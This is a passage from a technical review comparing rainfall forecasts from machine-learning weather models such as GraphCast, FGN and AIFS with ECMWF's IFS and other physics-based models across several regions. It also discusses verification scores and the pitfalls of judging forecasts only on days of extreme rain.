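The ECMWF row is the weak point of the table because Kalita and colleagues don't explain how they turned 51 members into the one forecast that mean absolute error and recall require. An ensemble normally has a CRPS well below its mean absolute error, whereas the two are equal for a single-valued forecast. At the West Sahel gauges, Vogel and colleagues found a mean absolute error of 5.36 mm for the raw ECMWF ensemble and a CRPS of 4.50 mm, 16% lower. The table's figures for Ghana are 3.92 and 3.94. ECMWF's CRPS there therefore looks like the score of a single-valued forecast, most likely the average of the members.

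Averaging would also distort the scores for heavy rain. Suppose 15 of the 51 members forecast 30 mm in a cell and the other 36 forecast none. The average is 8.8 mm, which counts as a rainy day at the 0.5 mm threshold but not as a heavy one at 10 mm, even though the ensemble gives a 29% chance of heavy rain. Over many days, averaging would produce too much light rain and too little heavy rain, as in the table. The convection scheme produces the same pattern, so the two causes can't be separated using these scores. Either way, a recall of 0.08 at 10 mm is poor evidence of how well the full ensemble could have warned of heavy rain.

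The CRPS gap is even less informative, because only the U-Net's forecasts were corrected with EasyUQ. The correction took the 18-hour network from an error of 3.81 mm to a CRPS of 2.71 mm, a 29% drop. If it had helped ECMWF by the same proportion, ECMWF's CRPS would have been about 2.79 mm, and the U-Net's lead would have shrunk from 31% to 3%. This is a rough calculation, but the U-Net's lead in mean absolute error is also 3%. TIGGE goes back to October 2006, so a fairer test was possible for much of the training period.

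A few storms could account for a lead of 0.11 mm over 55 days. The U-Net also trained on the score and rain record used to test it, and its ERA5 inputs arrive too late for real-time use. The fairest comparison in the study is between the U-Net and climatology, since both drew their probability forecasts from IMERG. The U-Net's CRPS was 9% lower than climatology's, which suggests that it learned something about the day's weather.

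The hybrid is a weighted average:

hybrid = 0.454 × U-Net + 0.546 × ECMWF

Combining the two forecasts makes sense because ECMWF tended to forecast too much rain and the U-Net too little, so some of the errors cancel. The hybrid had the lowest mean absolute error, 3.69 mm, but Kalita and colleagues chose its weight by regression on the same 55 test days, which makes the score slightly too good. The effect is probably small, because the weight is so close to one half that a plain average, which needs no fitting, would have scored nearly the same. The bigger drawback is that the hybrid caught 12% of days with more than 10 mm of rain, fewer than the U-Net alone, because averaging two forecasts that disagree lowers the peaks.

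### Nine years over northern tropical Africa

Walz and colleagues ran a much stronger test. They forecast rainfall over the 24 hours starting six hours after the newest data, in 1-degree boxes over land between the equator and 18° N, from the Atlantic to 35° E. Their U-Net was trained to minimize squared error, using inputs that included ERA5 fields and IMERG rain from the three previous days. They tested it on the nine years from December 2010 to November 2019, retraining it for each year on all the earlier years, so the result doesn't depend on a single season.

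For a fair comparison with the U-Net, the study also tested statistically corrected ECMWF forecasts. It corrected the ensemble with ensemble model output statistics, a method that fits a probability curve whose position and width depend on the members. It applied EasyUQ to ECMWF's single high-resolution run, as it did to the U-Net. In the main monsoon season, July to September, the raw ensemble scored worse than climatology until 2014 and about the same afterwards. The corrected ensemble did better, and the corrected single run better still. The U-Net with EasyUQ clearly beat them all, with a CRPS up to 30% below that of climatology in some places. It was also ahead in the other four seasons.

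Walz and colleagues split the CRPS into a part for miscalibration and a part for discrimination. The U-Net led because of its discrimination, which EasyUQ can't improve, so the lead doesn't come from the correction. The study also supports the direction of the Ghana result. In forecasts of whether it would rain at all, the raw ECMWF ensemble was much worse than climatology along the Guinea coast, including Ghana, and the U-Net's improvement over the ensemble was especially large there.

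The U-Net's lead may well be smaller in daily use. The network learned from IMERG's Final version, which NASA issues about three and a half months after the rain. A live system would need the Early version, which Walz and colleagues have not tested. It would also need ECMWF's live analysis in place of ERA5, though they expect that change to matter little. The grid boxes are about 110 km wide, so the test doesn't show whether the network can place a storm within a district. The test also covers only the next day's rain and compares the U-Net with ECMWF models that are now at least seven years old.

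The hybrid by Walz and colleagues averages the probability forecasts of the U-Net and the corrected ECMWF run with equal weights, so the weights were not fitted to the test data. It scored slightly better than the U-Net alone, mainly for rain amounts. They suggest that the physics-based model helps where it can follow easterly waves or weather arriving from outside the tropics. Giving the ECMWF rain forecast to the U-Net as an extra input did not help.

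### GraphCast, GenCast and FGN across the continent

Both U-Nets forecast only the next day or so. The best evidence for longer lead times comes from *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, September 2026), which tested three Google DeepMind models against the ECMWF ensemble over all of Africa, from one to nine days ahead. GraphCast makes a single forecast. GenCast makes an ensemble by refining random noise into plausible weather, a technique called diffusion. The Functional Generative Network (FGN) makes an ensemble by randomly varying its own parameters, and its developers trained it on CRPS. Google's charity, Google.org, funded the study but had no part in the design or analysis.

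The comparison corrects every model in the same way:

1. For the three ensembles, Nath and colleagues average the members. GraphCast's forecast needs no averaging.
2. Isotonic distributional regression (IDR), the method behind EasyUQ, turns each amount into a probability forecast.
3. They fit a separate correction for each model, lead time, rain record and climate zone, pooling all the grid points in a zone so that there are enough wet days.
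4. They leave out two consecutive years at a time between 2020 and 2025, fit the correction on the others, and score it on the years left out.

The last step makes this stricter than the potential CRPS, which fits the correction on the test data. Nath and colleagues also scored the forecasts separately against three rain records that combine satellite and gauge data: IMERG, CHIRPS from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and NOAA's RFEv2. They call an area wet in a given month if it normally gets at least 1 mm of rain a day.

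| Area | IMERG | RFEv2 | CHIRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | AI models ahead by about 0.17 mm a day | AI models ahead by about 0.08 mm a day | AI models ahead by about 0.08 mm a day |
| Wet, above 2,000 m | no clear difference | IFS slightly ahead before day 7 | IFS ahead at 5–7 days, but very uncertain |
| Dry | almost no difference | almost no difference | all worse than climatology, GraphCast least so |
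| Dry, above 2,000 m | no reported IFS lead | IFS ahead | IFS ahead |

The AI models' advantage in wet areas is the best-supported result because it appears in all three records. Averaged over lead times and seasons, their CRPS there is about 5% lower than that of the IFS. This figure is the median over only the grid cells where the difference passed a significance test, so it probably overstates the typical gain. With IMERG as the reference, more than half the cells passed for FGN in most seasons and at most lead times. With CHIRPS, at most about a quarter passed, and about one in ten would pass by chance at the 10% significance level.

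The gain varies by region and season. Maps of the 2024 and 2025 scores against IMERG show a gain of 7–10% in eastern and southern Africa outside the June–September season. In the Congo Basin it was 3–5% at every lead time. Around Cameroon and Gabon in June–September, it was more than 15% at one day but only 2–5% at longer lead times.

June to September was the hardest season for every model. The corrected IFS stopped beating climatology after about five to seven days. The AI models beat it until about day seven when checked against RFEv2 and CHIRPS, and still beat it at day nine when checked against IMERG. Forecasts were better in the other seasons, when even the IFS mostly beat climatology once corrected. The poor results of the 2010s therefore shouldn't be used to judge current physics-based forecasts in Africa.

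After correction with IDR, GraphCast, which was trained on squared error, had almost as good a CRPS at individual points as FGN, because IDR can undo smoothing that lowers rain amounts but keeps their order. At long lead times, FGN's gains over the IFS were significant over a larger area than GraphCast's, probably because averaging FGN's members removes some unpredictable detail that remains in GraphCast's single forecast. An ensemble also provides the whole rain maps needed for flood modelling, which separately corrected values at each point can't replace.

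Reducing the IFS to its ensemble mean discards the ensemble's spread, but this seems to have put it at little disadvantage. In *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2025) fitted IDR to the IFS ensemble mean, to the mean and spread together, and to ten separate members, and the three versions performed about equally well. Some overlap between the evaluation and training data is a more serious concern, because the AI models' developers fine-tuned them on ECMWF analyses from as late as 2022. But the gains held up in 2024 and 2025, which lie largely outside the training data.

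### High ground, dry ground and heavy rain

The evidence that the IFS leads in dry, high areas is weaker than the evidence that AI models lead in wet ones. The IFS lead appears in two of the three records, and CHIRPS has known faults in dry regions. It sets rain to zero wherever the long-term average is zero, and it reports too many rain events in other dry places. Nath and colleagues suggest that the finer IFS grid, about 9 km since June 2023 against 28 km for the AI models, helps it reproduce the sinking air that keeps some areas dry. They also expected the finer grid to improve forecasts of rain over mountains, but found no significant gain there in wet areas. A 9 km grid is still too coarse to represent individual storms.

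A separate study of East Africa by Cooper and colleagues gives some support for an IFS advantage over high ground. They tested forecasts from June 2023 to June 2024 and repeated the test on a later year. The raw IFS beat climatology for only the first two or three days for 24-hour rain, and for a day at most for six-hour rain. After correction with IDR, the IFS, GraphCast and FuXi, another global AI model, all beat climatology out to seven days, with similar scores. GraphCast did best over the Congo rainforest but was weaker over mountains. In the heavily populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda, it did worse than the IFS corrected by a conditional generative adversarial network. The network turns each IFS forecast into 1,000 possible rain maps, and forecasters in the region run it daily on ordinary computers.

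These comparisons don't show which kind of model is better for heavy rain. Nath and colleagues did not score high thresholds separately, and the CRPS gives little weight to rare amounts. Cooper and colleagues checked the distribution of amounts. Their generative network matched IMERG's light rain well, but above about 80 mm a day it underestimated the frequency of rain more than the uncorrected IFS did. Quantile mapping fixed this but worsened the CRPS.

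## Forecasts one to ten days ahead in other regions

Physics-based rain forecasts are harder for global AI models to beat in the mid-latitudes than in tropical Africa, because they are generally better in the mid-latitudes. The AI models are still more accurate in most comparisons for light and moderate rain one to ten days ahead. For heavy rain, which type is more accurate depends on the region, the grid and the rainfall record used to check the forecasts, and some published results are based on only a few storms.

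### The United States

Radford and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models*, tested GraphCast over the contiguous United States at lead times of one to seven days. They ran it from the IFS analysis and from that of GFS, the US global physics-based model. They compared each set of forecasts with the physics-based model that uses the same analysis, so neither side had better starting data. They checked the forecasts against ERA5, which supplied GraphCast's training data, and Stage IV, the US rainfall maps that combine radar with gauges.

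GraphCast beat both physics-based models on root-mean-square error and on the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS). SEEPS sorts forecast and observed rain into dry, light and heavy, with boundaries set by the local climate, and penalizes each mismatch. The heavy class covers roughly the wettest third of rainy days and in many places begins below 10 mm a day, so a good SEEPS is weak evidence that a model forecasts floods well. GraphCast also generally had the higher equitable threat score (ETS), with its clearest lead at low rainfall thresholds.

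GFS and the IFS forecast a more realistic mix of light and heavy rain than GraphCast did, whether the reference was ERA5 or Stage IV. Radford and colleagues also measured the area of each connected patch of rain. GraphCast forecast light rain over too large an area and heavy rain over far too small an area, as networks trained on squared error usually do.

When they widened the window of the fractions skill score (FSS), GFS and the IFS gained more than GraphCast. A wide window forgives a storm in the wrong place, but it doesn't forgive a shortage of heavy rain. Once the window covers the whole map, only the share of the map above the threshold counts, and the score becomes

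FSS = 2b / (1 + b²)

where b is the frequency bias. A model with the right area of heavy rain (b = 1) then scores 1 however badly it places the rain, while a smoothing network with b = 0.3 scores only 0.55. The larger gains of the physics-based models therefore suggest that their intensity was better than their placement. This is useful to a forecaster who needs to know whether heavy rain will fall somewhere in a large river basin, and less useful to one who issues warnings for a single town.

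Like neural networks, physics-based models can forecast too much light rain. In an evaluation at 126 New York weather stations from 2018 to 2021, GFS and the North American Mesoscale Forecast System, a US regional model, forecast amounts of 0.1 to 1.5 mm too often. GraphCast produced more light rain when it started from the GFS analysis, which differs from the ECMWF data it was trained on.

### Atmospheric rivers

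An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of air that carries large amounts of water vapour, usually towards the pole. Where the air rises over mountains or along a front, it can bring days of heavy rain or snow. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast and AIFS with GFS and the mean of GEFS, the US global ensemble, on 3,564 of these events from April 2021 to December 2024. It divides the events into 46,140 overlapping 24-hour periods and scores the forecast rain in and around each river against IMERG.

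The AI models were much better at forecasting daily rain above the local 95th percentile, the amount that only 5% of days exceed. One day ahead, their FSS was about 0.61, against 0.22 to 0.24 for GFS and the GEFS mean, using a window of 15 by 15 cells (about 400 km from north to south). The AI models also led on this score at day 10, and in North America, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand separately. The four forecasts were much closer together in predicting whether it would rain at all.

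The size of this lead is hard to believe. Even on day 1, rain in GFS and GEFS had a correlation with IMERG below about 0.13, while GraphCast and AIFS were above 0.70. If GFS had the amounts about right, an FSS below 0.5 in a window 400 km wide would mean that it typically put a narrow band of rain more than 200 km off after one day. Yet in the example from North America, all four models had the broad orientation of the rain right at short lead times, and GFS also had a realistic distribution of amounts on day 1. A processing error, such as pairing forecasts with the wrong hours, could produce realistic amounts with almost no match in position. The paper's narrow confidence intervals measure sampling variation and would not reveal such an error.

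Other features of the test also favour the AI models. GraphCast and AIFS started from ECMWF's analysis, but GFS did not. AIFS's training data may also include part of the test period, because ECMWF fine-tuned its first operational version on analyses from 2016 to 2022. The test also left out the IFS. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues cite earlier work on the western United States in which the IFS outlined atmospheric rivers better than AI models at short lead times.

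To match IMERG to the coarser forecast grids, the researchers kept the highest value in each block of cells instead of the usual average, which makes every model look drier than it is. If one of four cells has 40 mm and the others are dry, the block counts as 40 mm, so a perfect forecast of the block average, 10 mm, would look too dry. GraphCast and AIFS were still too wet overall, so their true excess is probably larger than reported, and the dry bias of GFS is probably smaller.

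Where IMERG showed heavy rain, the AI models forecast too much rain on the first days and too little by day 10, so their bias was near zero around days 7 and 8. This doesn't mean that the forecasts were best then, because errors in the rain's position can keep growing while the bias shifts from wet to dry. None of the four models consistently reproduced the observed peaks.

### The Indian monsoon

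The monsoon brings India about 80% of its yearly rain between June and September, through broad rain systems, thunderstorms and steady rain on mountain slopes. *How skilful are AI-based forecasts of 2023 Indian summer monsoon precipitation?* (Nizar, Schiemann and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution run at one to nine days, using IMERG and ERA5 as references.

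Three of their scores come from a method that compares whole rain fields. The structure score is positive when the forecast rain areas are too broad or too flat. The location score measures displacement. The amplitude score A compares the average forecast rain over the region, D(f), with the observed average, D(o):

A = 2 · (D(f) − D(o)) / (D(f) + D(o))

If a model forecasts 6 mm where 8 mm fell, A is −0.29.

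FuXi had the lowest root-mean-square error throughout, GraphCast had the best SEEPS at one, five and nine days, and the IFS had the best structure. No model had a significant advantage in correlation, location or amplitude over the season. The AI models' rain became too smooth at longer lead times, and FuXi had a dry bias and the largest amplitude error of the three. Forecasting too little rain can lower squared error because misplaced rain is penalised twice, once where it was forecast and once where it fell (the double penalty). These results cover a single 122-day season, and the models could rank differently in 2024.

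*GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* covers the 2021 to 2024 seasons at lead times up to three days. It doesn't compare GraphCast with a physics-based model, but it shows more clearly where GraphCast goes wrong. The forecasts' correlation with IMERG was 0.92 to 0.95 for daily rain averaged over the whole monsoon region, but averaged only 0.58 to 0.63 at individual grid points. GraphCast would therefore be much more useful to a water manager who needs the total for a large area than to a farmer who needs to know about one district.

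GraphCast forecast too little rain on days of heavy rain. The local 95th percentile of daily rain, averaged over the region, was about 20 mm in GraphCast and 29 mm in IMERG. Rain near 100 mm a day made up a noticeable part of the season's total in IMERG and almost none in GraphCast. On the Western Ghats, the steep range along India's west coast, GraphCast's peak rain was 15–20% too low one day ahead and 25–30% too low three days ahead. GraphCast was too wet in a narrow band along the Himalayan foothills.

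GraphCast's winds were much better than its rain. The day-to-day variance of its regional wind was 98–101% of ERA5's, while that of its rain was about 63% of IMERG's. ERA5 is a favorable reference for GraphCast's winds, so the contrast is probably exaggerated. Still, it suggests that most of the missing rain variability doesn't come from weak winds.

### Ecuador, Luxembourg and South Korea

Tests in smaller areas can show details lost in regional averages, but they include fewer independent storms. In *Assessment of high-resolution physical and AI-based precipitation forecasts in the Ecuadorian Tropics*, Iza-Wong, Moldovan and colleagues (2026) compared the IFS, AIFS, GraphCast and a 4 km physics-based global model from Destination Earth, a European Union programme to simulate the planet in fine detail. They tested forecasts one to ten days ahead against 2023 and 2024 readings from 30 weather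 stations on Ecuador's coast and in the Andes.

In Ecuador, AIFS had the highest overall skill, and the 4 km model was best at identifying extreme rain. GraphCast was the weakest both overall and in the mountains, so knowing that a model uses AI isn't enough to choose a forecast there. Most of the models forecast too much rain, especially in the Andes. Their frequency bias fell as the threshold rose from the 90th to the 99th percentile of rain, but stayed higher over the mountains than elsewhere.

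Iza-Wong and colleagues also tested experimental versions of AIFS trained on IMERG or on MSWEP, a dataset that merges gauge, satellite and reanalysis rain. These versions had the lowest bias and the highest skill on SEEPS and ETS, and the IMERG version was best overall. The forecasts were scored against gauges, so the advantage can't come only from scoring a network on its own training data. However, the test gauges may not be fully independent of the training data, because IMERG and MSWEP both use gauges and some of the 30 stations may have contributed.

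The evidence for extreme rain is weaker. If the 99th percentile is calculated over all days, each station has about seven such days in two years, and one storm can cause extreme rain at several stations. The 4 km model's lead is plausible because a finer grid can represent higher peaks, but two years of data from 30 stations are not enough to estimate its size.

In *Physics vs. AI in Weather Prediction*, Ur Rehman and Teferle (2026) compared GraphCast, FuXi and AIFS with the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), a widely used regional physics-based model. They ran the models for about a month around each of three damaging floods in Luxembourg, in 2016, 2018 and 2021. They set WRF up on a 12 km grid and corrected its state with local observations every six hours. All the forecasts reached only six hours ahead, so the test has little bearing on a forecast for next week. The only threshold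 tested was 1 mm of rain in six hours.

| | Recall | False-alarm share | Frequency bias | CSI | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRF | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GraphCast | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| FuXi | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| AIFS | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The frequency biases are calculated from the recall and the false-alarm share. AIFS detected the most rain, but it also forecast rain nearly twice as often as it fell. AIFS, GraphCast and WRF have almost the same ETS, which removes the hits expected by chance. Correcting WRF with observations raised its critical success index (CSI) from 0.31 to 0.34, an increase larger than the gap between WRF and AIFS.

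The ranking of the models varied between events in Ur Rehman and Teferle's scores, although they write that it was the same in every event. On CSI, WRF beat GraphCast in 2016, and GraphCast was marginally ahead of AIFS in 2021. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS on years that include all three floods.

At the peak of the July 2021 flood, radar showed an intense band of rain from Belgium across Luxembourg into Germany. Only WRF produced a band with a similar shape and sharp edges. GraphCast put the rain in the right area but made it too weak, AIFS produced a broad, smooth area, and FuXi forecast almost no rain. Averaged over that month, all four models forecast too little rain, by 1.2 to 2.1 mm per six hours. The flood peak favours WRF for the heaviest rain, but it is one storm. Comparing flood warnings would require higher thresholds and many more floods.

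South Korea's weather service has run GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet since 2024, starting them from three different analyses. Shin, Choi and Park (2026), in *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models*, report that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather generally beat physics-based models that start from the same analysis. That ranking is for weather in general, and the public version of Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain. They also report that, in their experience, AI models underpredict heavy summer rain. This supports the results from India and the United States, though the paper gives no rain scores.

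### How ECMWF rates its own two models

ECMWF runs AIFS and the IFS side by side, so it can compare them every day. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts AIFS's advantage for rain at up to one day of lead time. This is the largest gain, not the typical one, so a six-day rain forecast from AIFS is at best as good as a five-day forecast from the IFS. The article doesn't name the score or the threshold behind this figure.

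According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, AIFS Single forecasts are too smooth at scales below 1,000 km, and the smoothing increases slightly with lead time. The model can't represent rain peaks smaller than its grid spacing of about 28 km, and the smoothing lowers peaks further. In a February 2025 test, AIFS Single and the IFS forecast similar global rain totals, but convection supplied 47% of the rain in AIFS Single and 56% in the IFS. ECMWF says it is hard to tell which share is closer to the truth.

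AIFS Single also used to forecast rain day after day at certain fixed points, including one in the Fens of eastern England and one in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. Most of the false amounts were 1 or 2 mm a day, but some reached 25 mm. Developers traced the fault to training that gave soil moisture too much weight. They cut that weight by a factor of 100, and version 1.1 removed the false rain in July 2025. Studies that used version 1.0, such as the Luxembourg one, may include the false rain.

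ECMWF's corresponding list for the ensemble, *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, includes tiny amounts of false rain in dry regions, which the limits on rain in version 2 should reduce. It also includes artefacts over high ground beyond ten days, which are clearest in pressure and low-level temperature.

The IFS has different faults, several of which depend on its convection scheme. Cycle 50r1 addressed stationary showers by letting the wind carry part of the convective rain and snow, typically about 40%. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that, when checked against radar over northern and central Europe for summer and autumn 2025, the new version had smaller errors and matched the position of the rain better.

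Chevallier and colleagues also break down the slight rise in the ensemble's CRPS by rainfall amount. The rise comes from light rain, which the new version predicts too often. Above 10 mm in 24 hours, the new version is better than the old one, so someone who uses the IFS for warnings of 20 mm a day would gain from the upgrade despite the worse overall score.

The new version of the IFS still makes large errors in some weather situations. Hewson and Pillosu (2026), in *Evolving Systematic Errors in Precipitation Forecasts from ECMWF*, compared its short-range forecasts with gauge readings, using more than 10 million pairs. The IFS forecast too much rain in the afternoon, especially when the air had a lot of energy for storms, and its errors were smaller at night. In some kinds of weather, the gauges recorded about a quarter of the forecast amount, and in others about three times as much, so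 a forecast of 20 mm could mean 5 mm in one situation and 60 mm in another. In a blog post about the same upgrade, ECMWF (2026) adds that the IFS tends to forecast far too much rain when the air near the ground is dry and too little when it is almost saturated. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in a regional average, so the IFS can have a small average bias and still be wrong on a given day.

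| Model | Known rain error | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | smooth fields and low peaks | smaller in successive versions, not gone |
| AIFS Single | false rain at fixed points | removed in version 1.1, July 2025 |
| AIFS Single and ENS | traces of rain over deserts | version 2 of ENS has new limits on rain |
| IFS | showers stay near the coast | reduced in cycle 50r1, May 2026 |
| IFS | light rain too often | slightly worse in cycle 50r1 |
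| IFS | too much afternoon rain | still present in cycle 50r1 |
| IFS | too much rain in dry low-level air | still present in cycle 50r1 |

### Results by region and threshold

None of the regional comparisons tested IFS cycle 50r1 or version 2 of AIFS, so a gap of one or two per cent in their scores could have closed or widened since. In the table, "heavy rain" means whatever each study treated as heavy, from the upper end of the rainfall distribution to a single flood.

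| Region and lead time | Physics-based model | Record of rain | Light or overall rain | Heavy rain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1–7 days | GFS, IFS | ERA5, Stage IV | GraphCast | GFS and IFS on frequency | GFS and IFS are coarser than regional models |
| Atmospheric rivers, 1–10 days | GFS, GEFS mean | IMERG | small differences | GraphCast and AIFS on placement, above the 95th percentile | implausibly low GFS scores, no IFS |
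| India, 1–9 days | IFS | IMERG, ERA5 | FuXi on squared error, GraphCast on SEEPS | IFS on structure, no separate threshold | one season |
| India, 1–3 days | none | IMERG | no comparison | GraphCast a third too low at the 95th percentile | no physics-based model |
| Ecuador, 1–10 days | IFS, 4 km model | 30 gauges | AIFS | 4 km model, 90th to 99th percentile | few extreme days |
| Luxembourg, 6 hours | WRF, 12 km | up to 29 gauges, radar | AIFS on CSI, above 1 mm in 6 hours | WRF on the shape of one storm | three floods |
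| South Korea | several | not stated | no rain scores | AI models too low | no numbers |
| ECMWF, medium range | IFS | not stated | AIFS, by up to a day | AIFS peaks too low | score not named |

The atmospheric-river and Ecuador results for the heaviest rain are less contradictory than they look, because they come from different tests. The first test was of placing heavy rain correctly within a 400 km window, compared against GFS. The second was of identifying extreme days at single stations, compared against a physics-based model with a grid seven times finer than that of AIFS. A model can do better than GFS on the first test and still do worse than the finer-grid model on the second.

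### Mountains, storm type, grid size and reference data

Several causes could lower the peak rainfall that a network forecasts, and most of these studies change more than one thing at once. A few make it easier to separate the causes.

Grid size can't explain GraphCast's results in the United States. Its rain had a less realistic distribution than rain from GFS and the IFS even with ERA5 as the reference, and ERA5 has a slightly coarser grid than GraphCast. The shortage of heavy rain must have come from the network or its training. A coarse grid does matter when forecasts are checked against gauges or radar. An evaluation in the Sierras de Córdoba, a mountain range in Argentina with frequent flash floods, found that fine-grid versions of WRF generally beat GFS, which has a convection scheme. National weather services have also told ECMWF that their regional models have an edge over the IFS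 for the first two days.

Beyond about two days, the finer grid helps less in locating storms, since nobody can forecast their exact position that far ahead. It can still give more realistic probabilities of extreme rainfall. The Ecuador result is consistent with this, but Iza-Wong and colleagues pooled lead times from one to ten days, so it is unclear at which lead times the 4 km model does better.

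Rain forecasts over mountains can be too dry or too wet. GraphCast was too dry over the Western Ghats, while most models were too wet in the Andes. One likely reason is that a coarse grid turns a steep range into a low, wide hill. In 2015, ECMWF listed this effect for the IFS, which produced too little extra rain on windward slopes, where air rises, and too much rain in the sheltered valleys behind them. AI models have grids of about 28 km, coarser than that of the main IFS forecast in 2015, and are trained on ERA5 rain, which has the same defect.

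In Ecuador, though, part of the error came from the training data. The versions of AIFS trained on IMERG and MSWEP had less bias than the standard version. Retraining on better rain data may therefore be an easier first step in the tropical Andes than using a finer grid, although the 30 stations are too few to show whether it works in every valley.

The type of storm affects how much a network smooths the rain. An atmospheric river is thousands of kilometres long and its position depends on large-scale winds, which AI models forecast well, so their good placement at long lead times is believable, even if their margin over GFS isn't. A summer thunderstorm may last an hour, and its position is uncertain within a day, so a network trained on squared error spreads the rain out. The weak forecasts of summer downpours in South Korea and the smooth forecast of the July 2021 flood fit this explanation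 but don't prove it, because these storms also have the highest amounts and the smallest cores, and a coarse grid lowers such peaks too.

Daily totals can also hide errors in the timing of thunderstorms. *Global Diurnal Precipitation Cycle in the AI Model GraphCast* (2026) reports that ERA5 produces summer rain too early in the day and too little at night. A network trained on ERA5 rain may inherit that timing, and the error would barely affect a 24-hour score. The IFS also produces too much rain in the afternoon. Comparisons meant to inform decisions that depend on the hour, such as when to close a road, need totals over six hours or less.

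The choice of rain record matters most when measuring the size of a bias. Choosing the highest IMERG cell in each block made all the models in the atmospheric river study look too dry, and a faulty regridding of IMERG once made GraphCast look far too wet over India. Rankings are more reliable when they hold against two independent records. The US result for the distribution of rain held against both ERA5 and Stage IV, but these aren't independent, because ERA5 uses Stage IV data over the United States. Gauge readings also need checking. During the July 2021 flood, the gauge at Vatry in France recorded no rain while the radar and all four models showed a substantial amount, which suggests a faulty gauge or a very local gap in the rain.

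The analysis a forecast starts from can matter as much as the choice of model. In South Korea, AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based model when they started from ECMWF's analysis, but not when they started from the Korean one. Shin and colleagues suggest this is because the ECMWF analysis is more accurate and because the networks were trained on ECMWF data and so do best with similar input. A weather service that runs GraphCast from its own analysis shouldn't expect the scores other researchers got using ECMWF's. It should compare the forecasts with local gauges, using the analysis it will have when forecasting.

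## Judging forecasts of extreme rain

Tests in most regions favour AI models for light and moderate rain, but results for the heaviest rain vary. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, also found mixed evidence on extreme rain. Over Bangladesh, for example, GraphCast had the lowest root-mean-square error for rain one to three days ahead, but GFS and ECMWF's model had a higher CSI and a smaller share of false alarms for extreme amounts. Over China, whether AIFS or the IFS was better for extreme rain depended on the score. Messori and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of scores, reference data and cases.

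### Why a test on extreme days alone misleads

Testing a model only on days when extreme rain fell leaves out its false alarms on other days. Suppose 60 mm falls on 5 days out of 100 and the other 95 stay dry. Model A forecasts 60 mm every day. Model B forecasts 60 mm on six days and is right on four of them. A test on the five wet days alone would rank Model A higher, even though it raised 95 false alarms and Model B raised two.

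| Mean squared error (mm²) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| on the 5 days with 60 mm | 0 | 720 |
| on all 100 days | 3,420 | 108 |

Model A scores best on extreme days, but it would be useless for warnings. This is an example of the forecaster's dilemma, in which a forecaster who knows that only extreme days will be scored must choose between an honest forecast and a good score.

Judging forecasts only on days with extreme rain also makes good forecasts look too dry. Suppose a weather pattern brings 10 mm on 70% of days, 40 mm on 25% and 100 mm on 5%. The mean is 22 mm, and forecasting 22 mm on every such day gives a lower squared error than any other single value. But that forecast is 28 mm too low on the days with at least 40 mm, which average 50 mm, and 78 mm too low on the days with 100 mm. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) derive this effect in *Beyond the record* and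 warn that a shortfall growing with the severity of the event doesn't by itself show that a network fails on unfamiliar weather.

Some researchers also include the days when a model forecast an extreme that didn't happen. Loveday and Hertneky cite Robert Taggart's result that selecting cases by both forecasts and observations doesn't remove the dilemma.

### Scores that keep every day

A better method scores every day but counts only the errors above a chosen amount of rain. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) does this by starting the CRPS integral at the threshold t:

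twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F and y mean the same as in the ordinary CRPS. Raising every forecast and observed amount below t to t and then computing the ordinary CRPS gives the same result.

With a threshold of 15 mm, the twCRPS treats ensemble members of 0, 0, 10 and 20 mm as 15, 15, 15 and 20 mm. If the day stays dry, this ensemble scores 0.3 mm, a small penalty for the one member that forecast heavy rain. If 40 mm falls, it scores 22.8 mm. An ensemble with four dry members would score 0 mm on the dry day and 25 mm on the wet one. The first ensemble has the better average score only if 40 mm falls on more than one in eight such days, with the rest dry. Forecasting heavy rain every day would give a poor average.

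Researchers have to set the threshold from past rain, because choosing it after seeing the outcomes would bring the dilemma back. The twCRPS also ignores differences below the threshold, t. If t is 15 mm, forecasts of 0 and 14 mm count as the same, so researchers still need the ordinary CRPS to judge everyday rain.

A network whose amounts are always too low gets a poor twCRPS, even though users could correct this. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* therefore defines a threshold-weighted potential CRPS, which is the twCRPS of the forecasts after correction with EasyUQ, the same correction used in the potential CRPS. This score depends only on how well the forecast amounts separate extreme days from the rest. A network that never forecasts more than 20 mm could get a perfect score if 60 mm fell on exactly the days when it forecast 20 mm.

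### GraphCast against the HRRR at US gauges

Loveday and Hertneky tested these methods directly on rain by comparing 973 GraphCast runs, started at 00 UTC between 1 January 2022 and 30 August 2024, with HRRR runs from the same times. Both models forecast six-hour rain totals up to 48 hours ahead, and GraphCast started from the GFS analysis.

The thresholds were the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rain in ERA5 from 1990 to 2020, calculated for each station's grid cell. About 15 six-hour periods a year in ERA5 exceed the first threshold and one or two exceed the second, so the first marks heavy rain but not rare floods. Gauges probably record rain above both thresholds more often, because ERA5 has a dry bias over the United States and a coarse grid.

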